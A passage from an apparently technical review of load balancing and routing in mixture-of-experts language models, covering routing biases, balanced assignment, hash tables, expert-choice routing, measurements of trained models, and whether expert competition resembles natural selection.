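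If the example batch repeats with the same scores and a step of 0.001, the gap between the two biases grows by 0.002 per update. "Cat" switches to expert 2 after 51 updates, when the gap passes 0.1, and the first "the" switches after 151, when it passes 0.3. The loads are then equal, so the biases stop changing. Over these updates, $D(b)$ falls from 3.0 to 2.6.

Han and Zhong prove that when scores are fixed, as in the example, a token that switches experts always moves to one in a lighter load category, for instance from an overloaded expert to a balanced or underloaded one. They also prove that with fixed scores and a small enough step, every load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. Their experiments use 64 experts, six per token, and batches of 262,144 tokens, so the target is 24,576 tokens and the guaranteed deviation would be at most 63 tokens, or 0.3%.

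The steps used in practice are far too large for this guarantee. For each pair of experts, every token has a gap between its two scores, and the proof requires the step to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' gaps. All the gaps lie between −1 and 1, so with 262,144 tokens, at least two gaps must be within 0.0000076 of each other, and the step would have to be below 0.0000038. The usual step of 0.001 is about 260 times larger. With such steps, many tokens can switch at once and the loads can overshoot, which fits the fluctuations that Wang and colleagues saw with a step of 0.01.

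Scores also change during training, so Han and Zhong analyse a second case in which each expert's scores are random draws from a fixed distribution. Each update is proportional to the imbalance, with a step size that shrinks as $1/n$ at update $n$. They compare the running total of the objective with the total under the best constant biases. Under their assumptions, the expected excess grows at most like $1 + \ln n$, so the average excess per update tends to zero. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 updates raises the bound by only about 60%. The result doesn't cover the fixed-step rule, and it assumes that different tokens' scores are independent, which is at best an approximation for text.

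They also trained 216 models with a billion parameters each to tune four balancing rules. The table gives the best model for each rule, judged by validation loss. Imbalance is the average deviation from the target load:

| Balancing rule | Validation loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | 3.690 | 0.074 |
| Biases, fixed step | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Biases, step shrinking as $1/n$ | 3.682 | 0.089 |
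| Biases, step shrinking as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3.646 | 0.090 |

Biases again gave better predictions, but the load-balancing loss gave the most even loads in these runs. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who set the weight of their loss to 0.001, while the best weight in Han and Zhong's search was 1. The models processed about 26 billion tokens from a collection of Wikipedia articles with little more than 100 million, so they went through the same text more than 200 times. The differences in validation loss may therefore reflect how each rule affects overfitting.

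### Solving the assignment in every batch

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) had already tackled the assignment problem directly, with one expert per token. It uses an auction in which an algorithm bids for tokens on behalf of every expert in each round. Each bid on a token raises the bid needed to win it. When an expert is outbid, the algorithm bids on other tokens for that expert, and this continues until every token has a bidder. After 100 rounds, the algorithm switches to a faster, less exact method that still gives each expert the same number of tokens, but the total score may be slightly below the maximum.

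The selected expert's output is multiplied by a sigmoid of its own score and added to the token's hidden vector. The sigmoid gives the score a gradient. With top-1 routing, a softmax applied after selection would not, because the softmax of a single score is always 1. Gradient descent raises the expert's score for similar tokens if its output helps the prediction and lowers it if the output hurts. The router can therefore learn even from tokens assigned to an expert it would not have chosen.

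Balanced assignment guarantees exactly equal loads in training, with no dropped tokens and no penalty to tune. But it sends some tokens to experts with lower scores and requires solving an assignment problem for every batch, which Han and Zhong consider too slow to do in every layer. Lewis and colleagues reduced the work by splitting the tokens among 128 processors, each of which solved a smaller problem. They first shuffled the tokens between processors, because the tokens on one processor would otherwise come from only a couple of texts, and equal loads would force similar tokens to go to different experts.

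After about two and a half days of training on the same hardware, the balanced model had a lower validation perplexity than a Switch-style model and about the same perplexity as a top-2 model. It also processed 545,000 tokens per second, compared with 469,000 for the Switch-style model. But the balanced model had a single large expert layer, while the other two had experts in every second layer, so the speed difference can't be attributed to the assignment method alone. With two expert layers, the balanced model's speed fell to 475,000 tokens per second.

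The method can't be used unchanged to generate text, because a token's balanced assignment depends on the tokens that come after it. Lewis and colleagues therefore switched to plain top-1 routing after training. On validation text, this spread tokens across experts less evenly than the first choices of models trained with a load-balancing loss, but more evenly than the second choices of the top-2 model. Training with forced assignments had evidently led the router to spread tokens fairly well without them.

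### Fixed assignment

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, removed the competition. Before training, they built a table that assigns each entry in the model's vocabulary to one expert. The word "the", for example, goes to the same expert in every context. An expert's performance doesn't affect which tokens it gets, so the feedback loop behind collapse can't start.

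Loads still aren't equal, because a few tokens are far more common than the rest. A balanced version of the table assigns the most frequent tokens first, each to the expert with the smallest load so far. This helps, but a single very common token can still make up more than an expert's equal share of the load. Balancing made little difference to perplexity, which was 23.22 with a random table and 23.16 with a balanced one.

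These fixed tables did surprisingly well against learned routers. The results below are validation perplexities on Reddit discussions. A dense model with the same computation per token scored 24.90:

| Expert layers | Learned router with load-balancing loss | Fixed table |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 experts | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| One layer of 128 experts | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Five layers of 16 experts | 23.00 | 23.21 |

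Without a load-balancing loss, the learned router with 64 experts scored 24.80, barely better than the dense model. In a separate comparison of 4.5-billion-parameter models, a fixed table outperformed balanced assignment throughout training and allowed about 11% more updates per second.

A fixed table can't use context or be corrected by training. Its performance also depends on the vocabulary. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a table did slightly better than a learned router with about 8,000 vocabulary entries (11.58 against 11.67) but worse with about 268,000 (32.32 against 31.76). Rare entries may be part of the reason, since an expert gets too few examples of each to learn much about it.

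Roller and colleagues also tested whether similar words should share an expert. Perplexity was 23.90 when they grouped similar words and 23.17 when they spread each group over all the experts. They suggest that extra parameters are most useful for telling similar words apart, which is harder if one expert handles them all. Learned routers tend to group similar tokens, which may be a disadvantage that better balancing wouldn't fix. The evidence comes from small models that mostly had one expert layer, and the results with five expert layers favoured the learned router.

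### Experts that choose their tokens

Under expert choice, each expert ranks the tokens in a batch by its scores and takes the top $C = kT/N$. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) credits the method to Zhou and colleagues. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this value of $C$ gives the same total computation as ordinary top-k routing.

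The next table applies all three methods to the four-token batch. A fixed table has no scores to consult. In this example, it happens to assign "the" and "cat" to expert 2 and "saw" to expert 1:

| Token | Scores (expert 1, expert 2) | Balanced assignment | Fixed table | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9, 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| cat | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| saw | 0.7, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | none |
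| the | 0.6, 0.1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| Loads (tokens) | | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

Expert choice guarantees equal loads without an auction or a penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that every token gets an expert. Both experts pick "the" and "cat", and neither picks "saw" or the second "the", which pass through the layer unchanged. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that leaving tokens out is common in practice. This can be useful, because the model can spend more computation on some tokens than others, but nothing ensures that the tokens left out are the easy ones.

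The method also makes tokens compete for places in each expert, instead of experts competing for tokens. An expert can't gain load by scoring higher overall. Adding 1 to all of expert 1's scores, for example, would not change which two tokens it picks.

The main difficulty is that most language models generate text one token at a time. Suppose the model has produced only "the cat". Each expert then has one place, so expert 1 takes "the" and expert 2 takes "cat". Once the other two tokens arrive, each expert has two places, and each takes both "the" and "cat". The right routing for "the" therefore depends on words the model hasn't generated yet. The same problem arises when each expert takes its C tokens from a batch of many texts, because later tokens in a text still compete with earlier ones.

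During training, when the whole text is available, this dependence means that a token's assignment contains some information about the tokens after it. The model can learn to use that information to predict them. To measure how much such information could help, Roller and colleagues chose each token's expert according to the next token, which the model had to predict. Perplexity dropped from 23.16 to 1.97. With 8,008 vocabulary entries divided among 64 experts, knowing the expert narrows the next token to about 125 candidates on average.

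Expert choice leaks information less directly, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it could leak enough to identify a token. In a model with nine layers and an average of two out of 16 experts per token, the assignments can carry more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one token in their vocabulary of about 32,000 takes 15 bits. A model may not learn to use all of this estimated capacity.

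Wang and colleagues looked for actual leakage in a model with two billion parameters. When each expert chose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training loss fell by about 10%, a suspiciously large drop. Smaller groups should make leaks easier to exploit because more of the tokens competing for each place come from nearby text. Shuffling the tokens so that each group mixed different texts largely removed the drop, which is good evidence that the model was using information it wouldn't have when generating text. Their own method avoids the problem by updating each bias only after a batch, so a token's routing never depends on later tokens in its own text.

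The problem doesn't arise when the whole input is available from the start. According to the 2024 survey, one research group used expert choice in the encoder of a T5 model, which reads a complete input, and ordinary top-k routing in the decoder, which generates the output. Expert choice also suits diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once.

### How the balancing method affects router directions

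Biases and load-balancing losses may also affect the router itself differently. In the two models that Ahrac and colleagues compared, router directions were roughly two to four times as similar with the load-balancing loss as with biases.

Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of the load-balancing loss. For each token, these gradients move every expert's router direction along the token's hidden vector $x$, not only the directions of the selected experts. Hidden vectors usually have a nonzero average, so over many tokens all the directions could pick up the same component and become more alike.

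A problem with this explanation is that, under plain gradient descent, the load-balancing loss can't supply a growing shared component. For any one token, its gradients on the experts' scores sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The loss therefore moves some directions towards $x$ and others away from it, leaving their average unchanged. It could still make the directions more alike by shrinking the differences between them.

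The model with the load-balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which the model with biases lacked. The z-loss gradient for expert $j$ is proportional to $2 \log\big(\sum_i e^{z_i}\big)\, p_j\, x$, which has the same sign for every expert. The z-loss therefore moves all the router directions the same way, which makes it at least as plausible a cause as the load-balancing loss. Under AdamW, however, the changes from the load-balancing loss needn't cancel exactly. A run with the load-balancing loss and no z-loss would help separate the two effects.

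### A router made of running averages

In the router that Ahrac and colleagues built from running averages, each expert $i$ has a vector $c_i$ in place of a learned direction, and after each small batch the router moves it slightly towards $\bar{x}_i$, the average hidden vector of the tokens that the expert has just received:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\, c_i + 0.01\, \bar{x}_i$$

The expert's score for a new token is the cosine similarity between $c_i$ and the token's hidden vector, plus a routing bias that follows Wang and colleagues' rule with a step of 0.001. This router has no trainable parameters. The table compares it with three learned routers after 50 billion training tokens, with perplexity on held-out text from two collections, C4 and the Pile:

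| Router | C4 perplexity | Pile perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, load-balancing loss and z-loss | 20.54 | 11.82 | 0.526 |
| Learned, biases | 20.40 | 11.76 | 0.084 |
| Learned, biases and a loss per sequence | 20.44 | 11.77 | 0.102 |
| Running averages, biases | 21.01 | 12.09 | 0.037 |

The running averages gave the most even loads, with the busiest expert 3.7% above the mean. The biases still balance the loads, but this may be easier because the running averages change smoothly and gradients don't shift the scores between updates. Perplexity was about 3% higher than with a learned router and biases.

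That disadvantage is modest, considering that the router's scores depend on which tokens an expert received in the past and never on whether the expert's output reduced the error. An expert that handles its tokens badly will keep receiving similar ones until its bias changes. As with fixed tables, much of the benefit of having many experts seems to remain without any reward for good performance. However, Ahrac and colleagues tested only one model size, and they present the router as a test of their theory and don't recommend it for practical use.

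## What measurements of large trained models show

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and record which experts process each token. These records show how much some experts still dominate after balancing. The results depend heavily on the text used, and also on whether researchers count tokens, add up routing weights, or remove experts and measure the effect. Outside researchers have made most of these measurements. Information about balancing rules and failures during training comes mainly from the people who trained the models.

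### The same few experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, first released in January 2026, tested whether different subjects use different experts. They gave three open models questions from MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. For each question they recorded the probabilities that each router gave to all its experts at the last token. They then picked out a group of experts in every layer:

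1. In each domain, they averaged every expert's probability over the questions and ranked the experts.
2. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token.
3. They dropped any expert that did worse than another on both its average rank and the consistency of its rank.

They call the remaining experts a Standing Committee. Its share of the routing mass varied greatly between layers:

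| Model | Routed experts | Used per token | Committee members | Share of routing mass | Layers with a share above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

An even share would be 1.6% per expert in the first two models and 0.8% in the third, so routing is strongly concentrated. But the committees hold most of the routing mass in only 15 of the 90 layers, although the study's summary says they do so consistently.

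The third step also makes committee size hard to interpret. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert ranked first in every domain, so the rule excluded all the others, however much weight they had. The overlap between domains is easier to interpret. In OLMoE and Qwen3, pairs of domains shared about 7.4 of their top eight experts on average.

The main analysis covers only the last token, which is a more serious problem. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If these prompts did too, the study compared the nine domains at nearly identical tokens, where similar routing would be no surprise.

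A second test makes this less of a worry but weakens the claim that the committees are the same everywhere. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, which held 12% to 66% of the routing mass in the 14 layers they report. But only 8 of the 28 members were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer, and in six layers the two committees shared no members.

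Balancing rules act on each expert's load over a batch of varied text, so an expert can take a large share of exam questions and a small share of everything else and still have an average load. This helps explain how an expert can dominate one kind of text despite balancing.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether committee members matter by blocking them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of MMLU questions the model answered correctly fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked the committee in layer 2, to 9% in layer 10, where the committee was a single expert, and to 3% in layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

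Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the blocked models must have lost more than knowledge of the subjects. They may have become unable to answer in the required form. The study didn't compare this with blocking random experts or equally used experts outside the committee, so it doesn't show that committee members are special. Removing any expert with a quarter of the routing mass might do similar damage.

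The study also found that in OLMoE and Qwen3, question words such as "which" and "what" and common words such as "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains. Technical terms were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committees handle grammar and the framing of a question, and that load-balancing losses may work against this arrangement. They didn't train any models, so the suggestion about load-balancing losses is untested.

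### Similar inputs use similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a simple explanation for shared experts. The difference between expert $i$'s scores for two tokens is

$$r_i \cdot x - r_i \cdot x' = r_i \cdot (x - x')$$

If two tokens have close hidden vectors, their scores for every expert are also close, and they mostly go to the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors can still have similar scores. Measurements in five models showed both patterns. Both patterns also held for whole passages of web text and mathematics, where similar passages used similar experts and dissimilar passages sometimes did too.

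On this account, a Standing Committee reflects something the hidden vectors have in common, such as sentence structure. Experts can also look specialised by subject because texts on different subjects tend to have different hidden vectors. The explanation is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the hidden vectors are similar, and training shapes those vectors together with the experts.

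Human categories often predict routing poorly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by the same language model. The way a solution was written seems to have affected routing as much as the problem it solved.

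Routing can also change between reading a prompt and writing a response. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the Wimbledon tennis tournament used almost the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones used most on a single paragraph they had written themselves. The prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but substantially on text that included responses. The other 20 experts were therefore useful for responses, even though they had been inactive on the prompts.

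This collapse on prompts was much weaker without the special markers that normally surround a user's message, and a comparable model that doesn't reason step by step didn't show it, so it is probably not a general property of late layers. But it is a good reason not to do what the MMLU analysis did, which was to judge how a model uses its experts from prompts alone.

Lasy and colleagues provide the best evidence that experts specialise, though not by subject. They used each expert's most predictive features to describe when the router selects it, then tested how well a language model could predict selection from the description. These descriptions scored 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens the expert usually receives. The router sent each expert text from different collections roughly in proportion to each collection's share of the whole, rather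 than sending medicine to one expert and law to another.

The geometric account may also help explain why router directions are more alike in some models. Suppose every hidden vector contains a common part $\mu$. This part adds the same amount, $r_i \cdot \mu$, to expert $i$'s score for every token, so it always favours the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show for a simplified load-balancing loss that even loads require $r_i \cdot \mu$ to be nearly equal for all experts. This fits the suggestion that the loss makes router directions more alike. Biases in the router reduce the need for this, because a constant bias can cancel the constant advantage that $\mu$ gives an expert.

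Their measurements are consistent with this. The routers in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a load-balancing loss, responded less to the common part where it was stronger. Trinity-Mini-Base and Moonlight, whose developers avoided such a loss, showed no such pattern. However, the models differ in other ways. For example, Trinity-Mini-Base was trained with a different optimiser, Muon, and its hidden vectors didn't become more alike with depth.

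### Whether difficult tokens reach the best experts

Balanced loads and clear preferences don't guarantee that a token goes to the experts that would handle it best. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They took correct mathematical solutions that a model had written. At each token, they replaced the router's choice of experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. They drew these sets at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favoring higher scores. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the next token in the solution.

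They sorted tokens by the average probability under the alternatives. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Next-token probability, router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Next-token probability, best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

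For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. On fragile tokens, the best alternative choice of experts in the last layer raised the probability by 20 percentage points, but the router almost never chose it. The gain was 11 points in the first layer and 13 in the middle layer. In the last layers of the other three models, it ranged from 12 to 25 points.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the training signal, since neither the prediction error nor the balancing rules measure whether unselected experts would have done better. The router can therefore keep sending a token to an expert that handles it badly, even if a better one has spare capacity.

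The 20-point gap overstates what a better router could achieve, though. The best of the 33 choices can be identified only once the next token is known, and a router has to choose before then. Even if the differences between the choices were random, the best would still look much better than the router's. The router's choice was among the top ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, a little above the 30% expected by chance. Its choices on these tokens seem fairly ordinary, rarely the best but not especially bad.

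Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions, favouring sets of experts that had done better on difficult tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems over repeated attempts. But on the same Qwen3 solutions as before, the average next-token probability rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%. Some misrouting can evidently be corrected without changing the experts, although this small adjustment recovered very little of the apparent gap. Yoon and colleagues also did not compare their method with another kind of router training, so the improvement may not depend on testing alternative experts.

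### Routing as a congestion game

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, tries to describe the balance between quality and even loads with a single number. The model comes from game theory. Tokens are like drivers choosing between roads, and an expert becomes less attractive as more tokens use it. A token's cost for choosing expert $i$ is

$$-q_i + \gamma \mu_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the expert's quality, $\mu_i$ is its share of the tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how much crowding matters. With some randomness in the choices, the shares settle where

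$$\mu_i \propto e^{\,q_i - \gamma \mu_i}$$

If one of two experts has a quality advantage of 1, it receives 73% of the tokens without a crowding penalty and 54% with a penalty of $\gamma = 10$. Crowding limits the leading expert's gains in this model, whereas in Kiselev's model those gains reinforce themselves. The congestion game therefore always has exactly one stable division of the load, in which every expert has a positive share. This result follows from the game's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that real routers can't collapse.

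Mouzouni fitted $\gamma$ to 20 checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMoE's training, using each expert's average router score as its quality. The averages over all 16 layers rose and then fell:

| Training step | Fitted γ | Gap between highest and lowest quality | Normalised routing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 4.10 | 0.923 |
| 35,000 | 36.0 | 2.78 | 0.974 |
| 400,000 | 26.6 | 2.25 | 0.980 |
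| 750,000 | 15.9 | 2.19 | 0.979 |
| Final model | 8.5 | 2.24 | 0.974 |

The peak of 36 to 39 came between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Mouzouni concludes that tokens first spread across the experts during training, then the experts specialise while balance holds steady, and finally balance declines somewhat in exchange for quality. In OpenMoE, which has only four expert layers with 32 experts each, $\gamma$ was zero for the first 600 billion training tokens. It reached 35.6 at one trillion and fell to 27.3 at 1.1 trillion.

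The rise and fall of $\gamma$ in OLMoE is probably not noise, because the uncertainty ranges at the start, peak and end don't overlap. Three other ways of estimating quality gave similar curves. The curve is much harder to interpret. Between step 400,000 and the final model, $\gamma$ fell by about two-thirds, while entropy hardly changed and the quality gap stayed the same. A large change in $\gamma$ can therefore correspond to a very small change in how evenly the router spreads tokens.

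The quality estimates are also circular because they come from the same router whose loads the game is supposed to explain, so $\gamma$ gives no information about whether the experts are good. For the final OLMoE model, the game predicted loads on new text no better than an ordinary softmax with an adjustable temperature. Their average errors were 0.199 and 0.200 respectively, compared with 0.301 for assuming equal loads. Splitting tokens into four groups reduced the error, but separate softmaxes for the groups did better (0.133) than a game connecting them (0.146).

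The samples were small, with 50 short texts (673 tokens, or about 84 assignments per expert in each layer) for the main checkpoints and only 20 texts for the extra checkpoints around the peak. The last four layers did not show the crowding pattern at any stage, and two more layers lacked it in the final model. The paper's separate figures for groups of layers in the final model average about 18 over all 16 layers instead of 8.5, which suggests the estimate is sensitive to the details of the fit.

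Mouzouni also compares the final $\gamma$ of 8.5 with the weight of OLMoE's load-balancing loss multiplied by the number of experts, which is 0.64, and infers that training produced about 13 times as much balance as the loss accounts for. But the weight determines how strongly the loss affects each training step, and small effects can add up over more than a million steps. When OLMoE's developers removed the loss, the first layer collapsed, so training didn't produce the balance by itself. Mouzouni acknowledges that the comparison is observational and doesn't show what would happen with a different loss.

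### What developers have chosen

The number of experts per layer has grown quickly. Mixtral, the first open model covered in Li's survey of developers' reports, has 8 experts and sends each token to 2. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 and uses 8, gpt-oss-120b has 128 and uses 4, and Kimi K2 has 384.

Developers also differ in how they balance load across experts. According to Li, the Qwen team balances Qwen3 over the whole batch and uses no shared experts, so that routed experts can take on commonly needed work. Balancing over the whole batch matches the team's own finding that counting load over more tokens gives better results. Yoon and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 uses routing biases. DeepSeek-V2 limits how many devices a token's experts can be on, which reduces communication but means that the hardware layout partly determines which experts can compete for a token. When developers deploy a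 model, they can copy busy experts or move them between devices without changing the routing.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, dots.llm1 and OLMoE found different experts active on different subjects, while Mixtral's developers found little specialisation. DeepSeek's team also removed the most heavily used experts and measured how much performance fell, reasoning that it falls more when experts are less interchangeable. This is a better test than counting tokens, but like the other claims it comes from the team that built the model.

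The most detailed accounts of failures with balancing in place come from two informal notes by engineers about their own models. Such self-reports are particularly valuable for failed training runs because outsiders normally see only the finished model. However, neither note is peer-reviewed, and they aren't independent confirmation of each other because the two groups of engineers overlap.

### Dominance in late layers and idle experts in early ones

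In an undated note, Li, Jin and colleagues describe models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, eight of them active per token. They argue that the usual load measures, which count tokens and ignore routing weights, miss part of the problem. Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token and sends half of the tokens to each expert. The loads are equal, so MaxVio is 0. But if one expert has a weight of 0.9 whenever the router selects it, that expert has 45% of the routing mass, and the same formula applied to routing mass gives 0.8.

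By this measure, a minority of experts tended to dominate the routing mass in late layers. In early layers, the highest-scoring expert for a token tended to be barely ahead of the eighth, so the selected experts were nearly interchangeable with others just below the cutoff. Loads in these layers could be even when the experts had barely specialized. The detailed figure comes from one model after 40,000 training steps, trained with a weak load-balancing loss computed over single sequences.

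Li, Jin and colleagues also report that a strong router z-loss can cause severe collapse in the last layer, though it unexpectedly helped in the early layers. The z-loss doesn't depend on expert loads, so it can't be relied on to prevent such collapse.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in a note updated in August, describe a more extreme failure in early layers. Their main model has about 60 billion parameters and 31 expert layers, each with one shared expert and 768 routed experts, of which eight are active per token. They balanced the loads with routing biases. In a long training run, the routed experts' weights in the early layers grew at first, then shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size, while the shared experts stayed normal. Training and validation losses kept falling, though, and the load measures eventually looked healthy.

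When the engineers blocked all the routed experts in an affected layer, the model's quality barely changed. The router still sent these experts their share of tokens, so they were not dead in the usual sense, but they contributed almost nothing. The rest of the network had learned to work without them. Balancing their loads could not fix this, because the tokens were not concentrated on a few experts.

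The optimiser contributed to the decline. Ignoring minor corrections, AdamW changes a parameter $w$ by

$$-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} + 0.1\,w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $\sqrt{v}$ is their typical size. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ normally enlarges the updates of parameters with small gradients. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, is there to prevent division by zero. But if the gradients are around $10^{-9}$, the division gives at most about 0.09 instead of 1. The second term, called weight decay, keeps shrinking the parameter at the same relative rate.

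Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or switching to Muon kept the weights at a healthy size, but test results didn't improve correspondingly, so large weights alone are evidently not enough to make an expert useful. Giving an early layer its own task worked better. For only the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps, Jin and colleagues trained the first expert layer of a 180-billion-parameter model to predict the next token directly, so that later layers couldn't compensate for it. The collapse didn't occur, loads became more even, and the MMLU score rose by 2.8 points.

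This is striking if it holds up, and it fits other evidence that the early part of training matters most. The engineers used models that were narrower, deeper and sparser than usual to make the failure easier to see, so the failure may be less common in ordinary designs. DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed hash instead of learned selection in the first few layers. That removes the problem of a weak early router, but it wouldn't necessarily stop later layers from making the experts in those first layers redundant.

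Depth alone doesn't predict which layers will have collapsed or concentrated routing. OLMoE's unbalanced run collapsed in the first layer, and Fan and colleagues' small models collapsed at both ends. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the Standing Committees received 66% of the routing mass in layer 3, 20% in layer 16 and 71% in layer 19. These studies used different measures, and an early layer's routing can be concentrated for one kind of text while its experts contribute little overall.

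Jin and colleagues also examined models from other companies. They report collapsed layers in MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of Kimi K3, the routing biases overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens, and occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. Unlike the engineers' accounts of their own training runs, these measurements were made by outsiders, but they also come from an informal note. If the Kimi K3 result is right, the biases sometimes have more influence than the router's scores on which experts are chosen for a token. That need not make the predictions worse, since many of those experts may be nearly interchangeable. Testing the alternative experts on the same tokens, as Yoon and colleagues did in smaller models, would show how much, if at all, the overrides worsen the predictions.

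## Whether competition among experts counts as natural selection

Experts differ from one another, receive unequal shares of the tokens and change as a result, which is close to how biologists describe natural selection. The main difference is that a successful expert in ordinary training receives more tokens but does not leave more offspring, as a successful organism does. Whether the term applies depends on how much reproduction matters to the definition and on what counts as the population.

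### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce better than others, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents successful. The conditions aren't specific to genes or organisms, so in principle they could apply to parts of a neural network.

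In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from similar conditions but treats them as a matter of degree. Bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic are a clear case because they copy themselves accurately, they vary a good deal, and the ones that multiply do so because of their own traits, not luck or location. Collections that have these features only weakly are marginal cases.

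Experts meet the condition of variation because they start with different random parameters and train on different tokens. They also differ in success, at least without effective balancing. *Lazarus* (2024), a paper on a training system for these models, reports that the two most popular experts received up to 87% of the tokens in one training record.

Balancing can remove most of this difference. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calls an expert starved when it receives less than 5% of an even share. In four large models with routing biases, the average number of starved experts per layer fell to almost zero early in training and stayed there.

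An expert's success depends only partly on its own quality. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) notes that the original gating networks compared the experts' performance on each example. But a sparse layer can compare only the experts it selects.

The comparison fails on the third condition because experts in standard designs don't leave copies of themselves. *Cost-Penalized Fitness in FMA-Orchestrated Mixture of Experts* (2026) points out that these designs fix the set of experts at the start of training. A layer that begins with 256 experts ends with the same 256. Each training step changes an expert's parameters only slightly, so the expert strongly resembles its earlier self, but biologists don't count a bacterium as its own offspring just because it survives for another hour and resembles its earlier self.

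A dead expert stays in the layer and keeps its parameters. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) warns that such an expert is unlikely to recover under top-k routing. But *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026) counted 12 dead experts in a small image classifier with a balancing loss after ten passes through the data and only 4 after eighty, so some of those experts would be more accurately called dormant.

### Selection without reproduction

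One reply is that reproduction isn't necessary, and that it is enough for some things to persist and grow while others shrink. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, take this view of groups of parameters, such as single neurons. They give each neuron a "population mass" $m_i$ that multiplies its parameters, and they alternate ordinary gradient steps with a replicator rule that changes the masses. A neuron gains mass when its fitness is above average, with fitness defined as

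$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\right| - \lambda m_i$$

Shah and Khan trained one network with 768 such neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.1% accuracy. Removing the 35% of neurons with the least mass lowered accuracy to 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%. Every neuron started with a mass of 1 and none ended below 0.6, so no neuron went extinct during training. The experiment shows that selection can be combined with gradient descent. It doesn't show that gradient descent already includes selection, because Shah and Khan added the replicator rule themselves.

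This reply still has some merit. A plant that spreads through a meadow by underground shoots can crowd out its rivals without producing seeds, and it is hard to say whether it is growing or reproducing. But its new shoots are new parts, which can survive separately and acquire their own mutations. An expert gains no new parts when its load doubles, since the layer is using the same parameters twice as often.

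When a successful variant leaves many copies, each copy is another chance for a further improvement to arise, and complex adaptations can build up this way. An expert whose load grows gets more training, but any improvement comes from gradient descent on its parameters. Selection by persistence and growth could therefore explain why one expert handles more tokens than another, but not how either became good at predicting text.

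A second reply treats all the token assignments in a batch as the population, rather than the N experts. An assignment's type is the expert that receives it. If expert 1 has 30% of the assignments now and 40% a thousand steps later, its type has spread, much as a gene variant can spread from 30% to 40% of a population. This can happen even though the number of experts is fixed.

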